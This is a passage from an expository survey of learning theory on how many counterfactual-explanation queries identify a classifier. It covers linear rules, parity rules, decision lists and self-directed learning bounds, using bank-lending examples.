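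This speed depends on the error shrinking faster than the distance. If *f*(*d*) = *d*, a contrast may be up to twice as far away as the nearest one. Each query then cuts the interval to a quarter, and the number of queries is again proportional to log(1/ε). If the oracle may be wrong by up to 0.01 at any distance, one contrast shortens the interval to 0.01 and later ones are no better than labels. If the error shrinks much faster, as with *f*(*d*) = e^(−1/*d*)/4, the interval's length falls to 0.03 after one query and below 10⁻²⁹ after two.

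For linear classifiers, Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues use the l2 distance, let the inputs fill a ball of diameter 1 and define the error as the share of the ball that the guessed classifier labels wrongly. An inexact contrast now also gives a slightly wrong direction. If the query is at distance *d* from the boundary and the contrast misses the right point by *e*, the guessed boundary is tilted by an angle of at most *e*/*d*. When *e* is at most *f*(*d*) = *d*², the tilt is at most *d*, so queries near the boundary give the most accurate directions.

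If the learner knows that the boundary passes through the centre of the ball, it can get close to the boundary by querying an input near the centre. An input 0.003 from the centre is at most 0.003 from the boundary, and its contrast determines the rule to within an error of one in a thousand. One query is enough for any number of features, unless it falls exactly on the boundary.

Otherwise the learner can approach the boundary by following the contrasts. It queries the centre, then the contrast it receives, then that input's contrast, and so on. With *f*(*d*) = *d*², the first five queries are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 from the boundary. The learner then guesses the hyperplane through the last contrast and perpendicular to the last step. Its error is at most 2*ᵖ* times the last query's distance from the boundary. With two features, five queries guarantee an error below one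 in a thousand. With 20 features the factor is over a million, but a sixth query reduces the distance to at most 1/65,536², which is enough for the same guarantee.

Learning from labels alone takes far more queries in a ball. The bank may refuse only applicants in a thin cap at the edge, and the ball has room for many separate caps, which the learner has to check one by one. The number of label queries grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1)), which is close to 1/ε when there are many features.

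The number of queries needed depends on the shape of the input space. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, note that labels alone take only about log(1/ε) queries when there are two features and the inputs fill a square. A straight line that divides a square leaves at least one corner on each side, so querying the four corners finds an input with each label.

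But if the learner can't make up its own queries and can only choose which members of a random sample to have labeled, the number of labels it needs rises to the order of 1/ε, even in the square. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) traces the difficulty to rules that rarely give one of the labels. For these rules, the number of labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency of the rare label. Contrasts remove the need to search for an example of the rare label, as they did for boxes.

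Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues also consider an oracle whose errors are random and stay within *f*(*d*) only on average. For a threshold, the learner can repeatedly ask about both ends of the remaining interval until the two contrasts are close together, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least one half. For *f*(*d*) = *d*²/4, the expected number of queries needed to bring the error below ε is still on the order of log log(1/ε).

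The average error after a fixed number of queries falls more slowly because a few unlucky runs dominate the average, and bringing it below ε takes on the order of √log(1/ε) queries. With linear classifiers in several dimensions, the learner also cannot tell when its guess is accurate enough. Repeating a query helps only if the errors are independent, so it would not help with software that always gives the same answer to the same question.

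### Applicants the learner does not choose

A competitor may have only the explanations that real customers receive. If the contrasts are exact and the distance is l2, this restriction makes no difference, because the contrast for any applicant off the boundary determines the whole rule. Under l1 or l-infinity, the contrasts of *p* applicants drawn at random from a continuous distribution are almost certain to be enough. The common step direction is never parallel to the boundary, and the equations from random applicants are almost never redundant. Twenty customers who pool their explanations could therefore reconstruct a linear rule with 20 features from their real applications alone.

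With approximate contrasts, the learner has to wait for an applicant close to the boundary. Suppose loan amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bank has a secret limit. The learner estimates the limit using the contrast for the largest approved amount. For *f*(*d*) = *d*², the estimate is within ε of the limit if that amount is within √ε of it. When ε is 0.001, this is 95% likely after about 95 applications. With labels alone, the largest approved amount would have to be within ε of the limit, which takes about 3,000 applications for the same likelihood.

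In general, Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues' strategy needs a number of applications in proportion to log(1/δ) divided by the larger of ε and *f*⁻¹(ε), where δ is the permitted chance of failure and *f*⁻¹(ε) is the distance at which the oracle's error reaches ε. (Their theorem as printed has the smaller of the two, which would mean that contrasts give no advantage when *f*(*d*) = *d*².)

For linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the ball, the learner picks the applicant with the shortest step to her contrast and uses that step as the direction of the weights. With *f*(*d*) = *d*², an error ε of one in a thousand and a 5% chance of failure, about 950 applicants are enough, whether there are two features or two hundred. The number of applicants needed grows like 1/ε, as with random labelled examples, but standard bounds for labels alone also grow in proportion to the number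 of features.

If the boundary may lie anywhere, the factor of 2*ᵖ* returns, and here it multiplies the number of applicants instead of adding a query or two. This may be a weakness of the strategy, which uses one contrast and discards the rest. Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for thresholds, but not for random applicants in higher dimensions.

Explanations that do not identify the rule can still determine the decisions for some other applicants, and Otto and colleagues work out exactly which ones. Suppose first that the learner sees only labels, and that the bank approves an applicant at (2, 0) and refuses one at (1, 0). A linear rule changes its label at most once along a straight line, so the bank must also refuse an applicant at (0, 0). More generally, a refusal is certain for every input that the learner can write as a weighted sum of known inputs, where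 the weights add up to 1, are never negative for refused inputs and are never positive for approved ones. Here, (0, 0) is 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (2, 0).

A contrast adds much more, since it determines the label of every input nearer to the query and also gives a point on the boundary. After the l-infinity contrast (2, 1) for applicant (3, 0), the learner knows that the bank approves anyone with income of at least 2 and debt of at most 1, and refuses anyone with income below 2 and debt above 1. These groups fill two of the four quadrants around (2, 1), and the bank's decisions in the other two are still unknown.

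With more features, a single contrast of this kind determines the label for a much smaller share of people. With 20 features, it does so only for people who are at least as well placed as the contrast on all 20, or worse placed on all 20. The features divide the space around the contrast into 2²⁰ regions, and these people occupy two of them, or about two in a million. Otto and colleagues show that, for any collection of labels and contrasts, standard optimisation software can efficiently check whether a given person's label is already certain.

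Their results do not cover explainers that can change only some of the features, but the same equations apply. Suppose the explainer uses the l2 distance but never changes an applicant's age or how long she has lived in the country. The step from the applicant to the contrast then gives the weights of all the other features, up to a common factor, and the contrast still lies on the boundary. This leaves three unknowns, the two missing weights and the cut-off, so three contrasts are enough if the applicants differ suitably in age and length of residence.

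Linear classifiers are harder to identify when the features are not continuous. An exact contrast is so informative because it lies on the boundary and therefore gives the learner an equation. A contrast made of yes/no features usually lies some way past the boundary, so it gives only inequalities. Mansouri and colleagues show that for decision lists, which are linear rules when the features are yes/no, the number of contrasts needed under the Hamming distance can grow exponentially with the number of features.

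## When do contrasts help no more than labels?

A contrast gives the learner new information only if the learner could not have predicted it. Suppose that every input has a neighbour with a different label, and that the two always differ only in the same feature. The oracle can then always return that neighbour as the contrast. Once the learner knows which feature it is, it can predict each contrast, and only the labels give it new information.

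Implied labels do not help either, because no other string is nearer to the input than a contrast one change away. Mousawi and colleagues use an oracle of this kind, whose contrasts only add or remove the letter *a*, to hide a possible second generator.

### Parity rules

Suppose a hall has *m* switches, and some of them are wired to a lamp. Flipping any wired switch switches the lamp between on and off. If the lamp is off when all the switches are down, it is on exactly when an odd number of wired switches are up. This is a parity rule, which gives label 1 when an odd number of the features on some list are 1. There are 2ᵐ possible lists.

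With labels alone, the learner can flip up one switch at a time and see whether the lamp lights. This takes *m* queries, the minimum needed to distinguish 2ᵐ lists.

Contrasts save only one query. Flipping any wired switch changes the lamp, whatever the positions of the switches, so the oracle can choose which wired switch to flip. Mansouri and colleagues consider an oracle that always flips the same one, say switch 1. Its first reply reveals that switch 1 is wired, which leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ possible lists. The oracle can keep flipping switch 1 under all of them, so the learner can tell them apart only by their labels. The learner therefore needs at least *m* − 1 queries.

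Mansouri and colleagues put the contrast complexity at *m* − 1 or *m*. With two or more switches, it is *m* − 1, because the learner can start by asking about the input with all switches up.

| Query | Lamp | Contrast | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | on | 01111 | Switch 1 is wired, and the number of wired switches is odd |
| 01000 | off | 11000 | Switch 2 is not wired |
| 00100 | on | 10100 | Switch 3 is wired |
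| 00010 | on | 10010 | Switch 4 is wired, so switch 5 is not |

The last step needs no query of its own, since a fourth wired switch would make the number even. (If no switch is wired, the first reply contains no contrast, and the learner can stop there.)

This bound depends heavily on how the oracle breaks ties. An explainer that listed all the nearest contrasts would reveal every wired switch in its first reply.

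### A feature that reverses the label

With parity rules, the first contrast reveals one item on the list. Mansouri and colleagues also alter the "and" rules so that even the first contrast is useless, by adding one feature that can reverse the label. The rule gives its usual label when this feature is 0 and the opposite label when it is 1. For example, a form might record whether the question is "should the bank approve?" or "should the bank refuse?" The classifier answers yes or no, and changing the question always changes the answer.

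For the rule "*x*₂ and *x*₅" on five features, the query 00000 returned the contrast 01001 without the extra feature, which identified the rule. With the extra feature in last place, the query is 000000 and the nearest contrast is 000001. Changing features 2 and 5 would also change the label, but 000001 differs from the query in only one feature. This reply is consistent with all 32 rules, and the learner already knew that 000001 would have the opposite label.

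The learner therefore needs *m* contrast queries for *m* ordinary features, exactly as many as with labels alone. Letting the learner choose a radius does not reduce this number. For the unaltered rules, a single contrast is enough to identify the rule.

Mansouri and colleagues show that, after the same alteration, any class of rules over yes/no features takes as many contrast queries as the original class takes label queries. The increase is largest for "and" rules that may also require some features to be 0. With 20 features, two contrasts identify any of these rules, but adding a 21st feature that reverses the label raises the number to 1,048,575.

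Mansouri and colleagues call this a toy example and concede that the altered class is somewhat unnatural. Decision lists are harder to dismiss because people often write rules in that form.

### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of tests, each with a label. The classifier applies the tests in order and gives the input the label of the first test it passes, or a default label if it passes none. Rivest introduced the idea in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987) and suggested reading a list as exceptions followed by a general pattern. Rivest's tests may combine several features, but each test in this section uses only one.

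The first bank's rule, which approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both a job and savings, is a decision list:

- if she has a guarantor, approve;
- else if she has no job, refuse;
- else if she has no savings, refuse;
- otherwise, approve.

The label changes twice down the list, from "approve" to "refuse" and back. A list with no label change gives every input the same label. The lists with at most one change are exactly the "and" rules, the "or" rules and the two constant rules. For example, removing the guarantor test from the bank's list leaves the "and" rule "job and savings".

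Two contrasts identify any list with at most one label change, however many features there are. Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under the Hamming distance, the learner needs at least 2ᵐ⁻² − 1 contrasts if the list may have two changes, where m is the number of features. For ten features, this is at least 255 contrasts.

| Label changes in the list | Label queries | Contrast queries |
|---|---|---|
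| None | 1 | 1 |
| At most one | 1,024 | 2 |
| At most two | 1,024 | at least 255 |

A learner that sees only labels needs 1,024 queries in both of the last two rows because the class in each row contains the rule "always 0" and every rule that gives label 1 to a single input. If the oracle keeps answering 0, the learner has to ask about all 1,024 inputs. Allowing a second label change therefore doesn't affect how many queries this learner needs, but it multiplies the number needed by a learner with contrasts by more than a hundred.

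### A profile hidden behind two exceptions

To prove the bound, it is enough to find a set of lists that contrasts cannot tell apart quickly. Suppose a bank records ten yes/no facts about each applicant, where *x*₁₀ means that she has a guarantor and *x*₉ that she has an unpaid debt. Its list has this form:

- if *x*₁₀, approve;
- else if *x*₉, refuse;
- else if any of the other eight facts differs from the value the bank wants, refuse (this is a string of eight tests);
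- otherwise, approve.

Among applicants with neither a guarantor nor a debt, the bank approves exactly one of the 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles, for example 10110010. The learner knows everything about the list except which profile the bank approves.

If the learner sees only labels, this is Angluin's problem of the single hidden string again, and finding the profile takes 255 label queries.

Contrasts do not speed up the search. Let *a* stand for an applicant's first eight facts, so that *a*01 describes someone with no debt and a guarantor. Queries fall into four kinds, depending on the last two facts.

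| Query | Label | Contrast if *a* is not the profile | Contrast if *a* is the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*00 | approve only if *a* is the profile | *a*01 | *a*10 |
| *a*10 | refuse | *a*11 | *a*11 |
| *a*11 | approve | *a*10 | *a*10 |
| *a*01 | approve | *a*00 | *a*10 |

- **No debt and no guarantor (*a*00).** The label shows whether *a* is the profile. If it is not, the applicant would get the loan with a guarantor, so *a*01 is a nearest contrast. If it is, she would lose the loan with a debt, so *a*10 is one. The learner could have predicted either contrast from the label.
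- **A debt and no guarantor (*a*10).** The bank refuses the applicant whatever *a* is, and a guarantor would change that. The reply is the same for all 256 lists.
- **A debt and a guarantor (*a*11).** The bank approves her, and would refuse her without the guarantor. Again, the reply is the same for every list.
- **No debt and a guarantor (*a*01).** The bank approves her because of the guarantor. Without one, it would refuse her unless *a* is the profile. If *a* is the profile, no refused applicant is one change away, and the oracle may return *a*10, which is two changes away. The contrast therefore shows whether *a* is the profile, and nothing more.

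Each contrast query thus reveals no more than one label query about one profile. A learner with access only to labels could work out the oracle's replies itself by asking whether the bank approves *a*00 and then looking up the contrast in the table. Any method that found the profile with fewer than 255 contrasts would also find it with fewer than 255 labels, which Angluin's argument rules out. With *m* features, the profile has *m* − 2 facts, so the bound is 2ᵐ⁻² − 1.

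This reduction from contrasts to labels works for any set of rules behind the two exceptions. Mansouri and colleagues also apply it to rules that join several "and" rules with "or". The debt test is needed when the bank may approve many of the hidden profiles, because the oracle must then have an uninformative refusal to return for each one, but it is unnecessary for a single profile. If being free of debt is one more fact that the bank may or may not want, there are 512 possible profiles, and the same reasoning raises the bound for ten features from 255 to 511.

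The bank's rule is also linear. It gives an applicant one point for each of the eight facts that matches the profile, adds nine points for a guarantor, subtracts one for a debt, and approves her if the total is at least eight. Because the features are yes/no, a contrast can only flip whole features, and flipping the guarantor alone reverses the decision for all but two of the 1,024 possible applicants. If the features were numeric and the explainer used the straight-line distance, a single contrast would normally reveal all these weights.

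Better tie-breaking would not solve the learner's problem here, although it did with parity rules. If the explainer listed all the nearest contrasts, an applicant one fact away from the profile would hear about that fact as well as about the guarantor. A query about *a*00 would thus check *a* and the eight profiles that differ from it in one fact. Since each query would rule out at most nine profiles, the learner would still need at least 29 queries. With 30 features, it would need more than nine million.

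The bound depends on requiring exact identification. Someone who assumes that this bank lends only to people with guarantors is wrong about one possible applicant in 1,024. Rivest proved that a learner can efficiently find an approximately correct decision list from random labelled examples. There are fewer than 10⁵¹ lists on 30 features, so by a standard bound for finite classes, about 12,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Identifying the list exactly can take at least 268 million contrasts. The difference comes from inputs that hardly ever occur in a random sample, though they may matter a good deal to an applicant with the profile the bank wants.

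### Would another distance help?

All these bounds assume the Hamming distance, which counts every change equally. Mansouri and colleagues accept that other distances might make the altered "and" rules easy to learn, but they suspect such distances would look unnatural.

For that class, the concession seems too cautious. The explainer can give each feature a weight and measure distance by adding up the weights of the changed features. If the extra feature weighs more than all the others combined, the query 000000 returns 010010 for the rule "*x*₂ and *x*₅", and one contrast is again enough. Explanation software already adjusts distances in similar ways. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes setting the distance to infinity for contrasts that change something a person cannot act on.

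Prices do not help with parity rules. The nearest contrast now flips the cheapest wired switch. If the cheapest switch of all is wired, every contrast flips that one, and the learner needs *m* − 1 queries as before. (Stranger distances could do better, but none brings the number below *m*/2.)

Weighting the features differently does not help with decision lists either. A distance that gave guarantors and debts large weights would reveal this particular bank's profile in one reply. But the explainer has to fix the weights before the learner knows which list is the true one, and another list may have its exceptions on other features. Whatever the weights are, the feature with the smallest weight can take the place of the guarantor, and the feature with the second smallest can take the place of the debt. All four kinds of query then give the results shown in the table, so the bound of 2ᵐ⁻² −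 1 holds for every distance that adds up fixed feature weights.

A distance could avoid the bound only if the weight it gave one change depended on the applicant's other facts or on what else changes. Mansouri and colleagues do not offer such a distance for decision lists. It would also have to make sense to the people who receive the explanations, and a distance designed to expose hidden profiles might not.

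### The same feature again and again

The bank with the hidden profile has 1,024 possible applicants and refuses 511 of them. It can truthfully tell each of the 511 that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. It can also tell all but one of the 512 applicants with guarantors that they would have been refused without one. Pooling these explanations helps much less than it did for customers of a bank with a linear rule on numeric features. If 100 refused applicants with different profiles and no debts compare their letters, they find the same sentence in each and rule out only their own 100 profiles.

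Readers of such letters may also draw the wrong conclusion from the repetition. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation lacked information the participants were looking for, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions. Someone who sees the same feature in every contrast might assume that it matters most. With the lamp, this would be a mistake, because all the wired switches have the same effect and switch 1 appears in every contrast only because the oracle selects it over the others.

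Advice about the lamp can also stop working if something else changes before anyone follows it. The loan applicant imagined by Günther and colleagues faced the same risk. Suppose the lamp is off and putting switch 1 up would turn it on. If somebody flips another wired switch first, the lamp comes on, and putting switch 1 up then turns it off.

In the hidden profile, a refused applicant correctly learns from the contrast that a guarantor would get her the loan, but she doesn't learn that any of her other facts counted against her. Barocas and colleagues see this as a general weakness of contrasts compared with the "principal reasons" that lenders in the United States must give when they refuse credit. A notice usually lists no more than four reasons. One method in the official guidance is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for all applicants,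 although Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders use it.

If this bank applied that method to its points system, with applicants spread evenly over all possibilities, a refused applicant without a debt would read first that she lacks a guarantor, and then up to three facts that do not match the profile. A learner could correct those facts, apply again and read the next notice. Three notices would always be enough to find the profile, compared with 255 contrasts. The notices are more informative because they list what lowered the score, even when changing it would not have altered the decision.

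A person who keeps seeing the same feature can also ask for a contrast that leaves it unchanged. This bank approves only one profile without a guarantor, so the answer to "what if I can't find a guarantor?" reveals that whole profile at once. With the lamp, each such request reveals one more wired switch. If a decision list has several exceptions that lead to approval, the applicant may have to exclude them one after another before she hears about anything else.

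Some software varies its contrasts automatically. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) cites a method for linear models that prevents two contrasts from changing the same feature, and notes that explainers for images mostly lack anything similar. A bank may not want this variety, because Barocas and colleagues warn that giving people more, and more diverse, explanations eventually risks revealing the model. Here, one extra explanation to one refused applicant would be enough to reveal it.

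## Is there a lower limit that no choice of distance avoids?

An explainer whose contrasts reveal little under the Hamming distance could switch to another distance. Reweighting the features does not help with decision lists, but there are too many other distances to check individually. Mansouri and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every distance on any finite set of inputs. The bound comes from an older problem in which a learner makes predictions and only its mistakes are counted.

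### Paying only for mistakes

In self-directed learning, the learner must predict the label of every input, in an order it chooses. It sees the true label after each prediction, and only wrong predictions count against it. Goldman and Sloan (1994), in *The Power of Self-Directed Learning*, give the example of an allergist who must test every patient for every allergen. For each test she chooses between a mild scratch test and a stronger one under the skin, and a wrong choice leads to a second visit or a bad reaction. Since she has to do all the tests anyway, only the number of wrong choices matters, and she can take the patients in the order that helps her most.

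The first bank shows how much the order of applicants can help the learner. The bank approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both a job and savings, and the learner knows only that gaining one of these never hurts an applicant. The learner starts with the applicant who has nothing, then considers those with one fact in their favour, then two, and so on. It predicts a refusal unless the applicant has everything that some earlier approved applicant had.

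| Applicant | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | refuse | refuse |
| 100 | refuse | refuse |
| 010 | refuse | refuse |
| 001 | refuse | **approve** |
| 110 | refuse | **approve** |
| 101 | approve | approve |
| 011 | approve | approve |
| 111 | approve | approve |

The two mistakes are exactly the two ways to get a loan: a guarantor, or a job and savings.

The self-directed learning complexity of a class, written SD, is the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee not to exceed, whichever concept is true. For the bank's class of 20 rules, SD is 3. No rule in the class has more than three minimal ways to get a loan, so the method above makes at most three mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer, because the bank might approve everyone with at least two facts in their favour. Its decisions on 100, 010 and 001 could then be any combination, and the learner could be wrong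 about all three.

SD counts only wrong predictions, so it is never larger than the number of label queries, and it is often much smaller. Finding one hidden string among a million takes up to a million label queries but only one mistake, because the learner can keep predicting 0 until it is wrong. Goldman and Sloan show that learning an "and" rule without negations also takes one mistake, and that learning one with negations takes two.

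Parity rules can lead to many more wrong predictions. In the hall with *m* switches, the learner can sometimes work out what the lamp will do. For example, the effects of switch 1 alone and switch 2 alone determine the effect of both together. When the learner cannot work out the answer, both answers are still possible, so its prediction may be wrong. This can happen *m* times, so SD is *m*.

### From mistakes to contrasts

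The bound of Mansouri and colleagues is that the contrast complexity of a class is at least SD/2, rounded up, under every distance.

The proof turns any learner that uses contrast queries into a self-directed learner. Suppose the first learner asks about applicant 100 and the distance is Hamming distance. The self-directed learner has no oracle that returns contrasts, so it finds the contrast itself.

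1. It predicts that the bank refuses 100, and finds out the true decision. This costs at most one mistake. Here it costs none.
2. It goes through the other applicants in order of their distance from 100, and predicts for each one the decision that 100 received. It is right about 000. When it reaches 110 it predicts a refusal and is wrong.
3. Everyone nearer to 100 had the same label as she did, so 110 is a nearest contrast. The self-directed learner passes it on as the oracle's reply.

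If an earlier search found an applicant's label, the learner uses that label instead of predicting one. If it goes through all the applicants without a mistake, no contrast exists.

Each contrast query causes at most two mistakes in this simulation, one on the query and one on the contrast. Once the first learner has identified the rule, the self-directed learner can predict all remaining labels correctly. So if *q* contrast queries are always enough, the self-directed learner makes at most 2*q* mistakes, and *q* must be at least SD/2.

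This means that, whatever the distance, the 20 loan rules need at least two contrasts and parity rules need at least *m*/2. The lamp with 20 switches therefore needs at least ten.

The proof uses distance only to order the search through the inputs around a query, and that order must not depend on the unknown rule. The explainer could therefore change the distance after every reply, as long as the learner knows the new one. The argument fails if the contrast encodes the answer, because then the learner cannot find the contrast by searching outwards.

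### Counting the possible replies

Counting the possible replies gives a cruder bound. With |*X*| inputs, a contrast query has at most 2|*X*| possible replies (64 for the 32 strings of five bits). A series of *q* replies can therefore distinguish at most (2|*X*|)^*q* concepts, so identifying one of *N* concepts takes at least log *N* / log(2|*X*|) contrasts.

The two bounds differ for the class of all rules over ten yes/no features. There are 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Each reply has at most 2,048 = 2¹¹ possible values, so the learner needs at least 1,024/11 contrasts, which rounds up to 94. Every labelling is possible, so every prediction can be wrong. SD is therefore 1,024, and by the other bound the learner needs at least 512 contrasts.

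The larger figure is exact for a suitable distance. Suppose the distance gives less weight to having a guarantor than to any other feature. Each applicant's nearest neighbour is then a twin who differs only in that feature. If the twin has a different label, the oracle returns the twin as the contrast. If it returns someone else, or nobody, the twin must have the same label. Each query therefore reveals both labels, so 512 queries are enough to determine all 1,024. For a learner that knows nothing about the rule in advance, contrasts can halve the number of queries, but no distance can reduce it further.

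With a code, the learner could need far fewer queries. Suppose the learner and the oracle agree in advance on 94 applicants to ask about. The replies give the learner those 94 labels directly. In 93 of the replies, the oracle also returns an applicant whose ten digits give the labels of ten of the others. That covers the remaining 930, so 94 queries are enough. The difference between 94 and 512 comes from requiring the returned input to be a nearest one.

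Neither bound is always the better one, as a calculation for some of the earlier classes shows.

| Class on ten yes/no features | Counting bound | SD/2, rounded up | Contrasts that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" rules without negations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "And" rules with negations | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Parity rules | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| All rules | 94 | 512 | 512 |

The last column uses the Hamming distance, except for the class of all rules, where one feature has less weight than the others. Counting works well when the class is large but its rules are easy to tell apart. It doesn't capture the difficulty of parity rules, because it treats the oracle as using all its possible replies.

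### Why a small VC dimension does not help

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is learning theory's standard measure of how rich a class is when learning from random labelled examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For the bank's secret lending limit, the VC dimension is 1, because a single amount can be approved or refused depending on the limit, but no limit approves the larger of two amounts and refuses the smaller.

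A class with a small VC dimension does not necessarily need few contrasts, even though the number of random examples needed for an approximately correct rule depends mainly on the VC dimension. Goldman and Sloan found an early sign of this. Extending the sides of a regular pentagon gives five lines that cut the plane into 16 regions. The inputs are the lines and the concepts are the regions. A region labels a line 0 if it is on the same side of that line as the pentagon, and 1 otherwise. Any two of the lines cross and make four regions, so the class shatters every pair. Three lines make only seven regions, but shattering them would take eight labellings, so the VC dimension is 2. However, SD is 3 for the pentagon and for every larger regular polygon with an odd number of sides.

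The difference between 2 and 3 is small, but Christian Kuhlmann later constructed, for every number *m*, a class with VC dimension 2 and SD at least *m*. Mansouri and colleagues point out that some class with VC dimension 2 therefore needs at least 500 contrasts under every distance, another needs at least 5,000, and no formula that uses only the VC dimension can give an upper limit.

The VC dimension does not give a lower limit either. For "and" rules without negations, it equals the number of features, yet one contrast identifies any such rule.

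Classes with VC dimension 1 are an exception. Goldman and Sloan proved that SD is always 1 for these classes if the set of inputs is finite. Mansouri and colleagues proved that, for every such class, some distance reduces the number of contrasts to two or fewer. Their smallest example has three inputs and four rules.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
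| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A self-directed learner first predicts that *a* has label 0. This is wrong only under rule 1, so a mistake identifies the rule. It then predicts that *c* has label 1, which is wrong only under rule 4. If both predictions are correct, rules 2 and 3 remain. They differ only in their label for *b*, so the learner makes at most one mistake in total.

One contrast is not enough, whatever the distance. Suppose the learner asks about *a* and the nearest other input is *b*. The oracle can reply that *a* has label 0 and *b* has label 1, which fits both rules 3 and 4. If the nearest input is *c* instead, the reply "*a* is 0, *c* is 1" fits both rules 2 and 3. The other cases are similar, so the learner needs 2 contrasts, although the SD bound gives only 1.

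Two contrasts are enough if the distance places *a* and *b* close together and *c* far from both. The learner asks about *a* and *c*. If *a* has label 1, the model is rule 1. If *a* has label 0 and its contrast is *c*, then *b* must also have label 0, so the model is rule 2. If the contrast is *b*, the label of *c* decides between rules 3 and 4. The general proof also chooses the distance to suit the particular class. Such a distance always exists, but it may be unrelated to what an applicant would call similar.

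### Where the bound is far too low

For larger classes, SD can be far smaller than the number of contrasts. In the example of the bank with the hidden profile, a learner that asks for contrasts may have to try 255 profiles. A self-directed learner may try just as many, but it predicts a refusal each time and is wrong only when it reaches the hidden profile.

Mansouri and colleagues show that a self-directed learner can identify any decision list on *m* features with a number of mistakes that grows no faster than *m*². For each possible test, such as "has a guarantor", the learner goes through the applicants who pass it and predicts that they all have the same label as the first. Checking whether they do takes at most two mistakes. If they do, the test can go at the top of the list. There are 2*m* possible tests, two for each feature, so finding all the tests that can go at the top takes at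 most 4*m* mistakes. The learner then sets aside everyone who passes one of those tests and repeats the procedure on the rest.

With 30 features, this takes fewer than 4,000 mistakes, so the SD bound is at most 2,000 contrasts. Under the Hamming distance, the learner needs at least 268 million contrasts. Nobody has shown how much a better choice of distance could reduce this difference.

The gap also appears for rules that join several "and" rules with "or". If no condition is negated, logicians call such a rule a monotone DNF and each of its "and" rules a term. The first bank's rule has two terms. Goldman and Sloan's method makes at most one mistake per term, as in the table of eight applicants, and SD for rules with up to *s* terms is *s*.

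Under the Hamming distance, contrasts can cost far more. Suppose a bank records 30 facts in three groups of ten, and also whether an applicant has an account and a guarantor. It approves

- anyone with a guarantor;
- anyone with an account and all ten facts in at least one group;
- anyone with an account and a certain 27 of the 30 facts, which leave out one fact from each group.

This rule has five terms, and the learner knows all of it except which three facts the last term leaves out, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possibilities. A label is informative only if the applicant lacks exactly one fact in each group, and then it tests a single possibility. The contrasts add no information, because the oracle can always answer by changing the guarantor, the account or both, as it did with the hidden profile. The learner needs at least 999 contrasts, compared with five mistakes.

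### A distance that changes after every reply

Mansouri and colleagues know of no natural fixed distance that closes this gap, but one that changes during learning does. After each reply, the explainer and the learner recompute the distance between two inputs as the share of remaining rules that label them differently. Two applicants are close if almost all the remaining rules give them the same label.

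The learner then keeps asking about the same applicant, who has nothing in her favour. For the first bank, which has 20 possible rules, the search goes like this.

| | Rules left | Distance from 000 to 001 | Distance from 000 to 110 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 20 | 5/20 | 13/20 | 001 |
| Second query | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 110 |

The first contrast shows that a guarantor is enough for approval. All five remaining rules now approve everyone with a guarantor, so those applicants move to the greatest possible distance, and the second contrast has to be someone without one, in this case 110. The applicants 100 and 010 are now nearer than 110, at a distance of 2/5, which means the bank refuses them, and only the true rule is left.

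In general, each contrast is a new term. An applicant with only the facts in a term is always at least as near as one with extra facts, since every rule that approves the former also approves the latter. A rule with *s* terms therefore takes at most *s* contrasts, and the bank with 32 features needs five instead of 999. The self-directed (SD) bound still applies because a self-directed learner can also recompute the distances, so no changing distance could bring the number of contrasts below *s*/2.

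This only works if the explainer keeps a record of what it has already told the learner. That is easy in program synthesis, where one designer controls both the explainer and the learner, but a bank that writes to thousands of separate customers has no single learner to track.

### Contrasts taken from a list of real people

So far, both the learner and the self-directed learner could ask about any possible input. Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024), in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, consider a learner that predicts labels only for a given finite list of inputs, and take the worst case over all lists. This can raise the number of mistakes. Goldman and Sloan showed that learning box rules on a full grid requires two mistakes for any number of features, because the learner can approach the box from two opposite corners. Devulapalli and Hanneke show that on the worst list, learning box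 rules with *d* features requires 2*d* mistakes.

They calculate such numbers with a game. In each round, an adversary labels as many inputs on the list as it likes, and then the learner labels one of the others. The adversary tries to make the game last, and all the labels together must fit some rule in the class. Each round stands for one mistake. With 20 features, for example, the list might contain 40 applicants who are average in everything except one feature, which is very high or very low. Every possible labelling of these 40 people fits some box rule. The adversary can therefore label none of them, so the learner labels one per round and the game lasts 40 rounds.

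Suppose an explainer returns only real people from its records, the records contain just the same 40 people, and the learner can ask only about them. The SD bound implies that the learner needs at least 20 contrasts to know all 40 labels, under any distance. If every input were allowed, two contrasts would identify the whole box.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies another variation, in which the learner finds out the true label only when it predicts 1, just as a customer finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Depending on the class, the worst-case number of mistakes over *n* predictions stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than log *n*, grows roughly like √*n*, or grows in proportion to *n*.

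A learner searching for a single hidden string makes one mistake with full feedback, but now makes about √*n*. Suppose there are 100 strings, and each appears 100 times on the list. The learner can try each string once and make up to 99 wrong guesses, or it can stop early and risk missing all 100 copies of the right one. With this kind of feedback, a learner also could not simulate a contrast query as in the proof of the SD bound. As it searched around a refused applicant, it would predict one refusal after another, get no feedback, and pass the contrast without detecting it.

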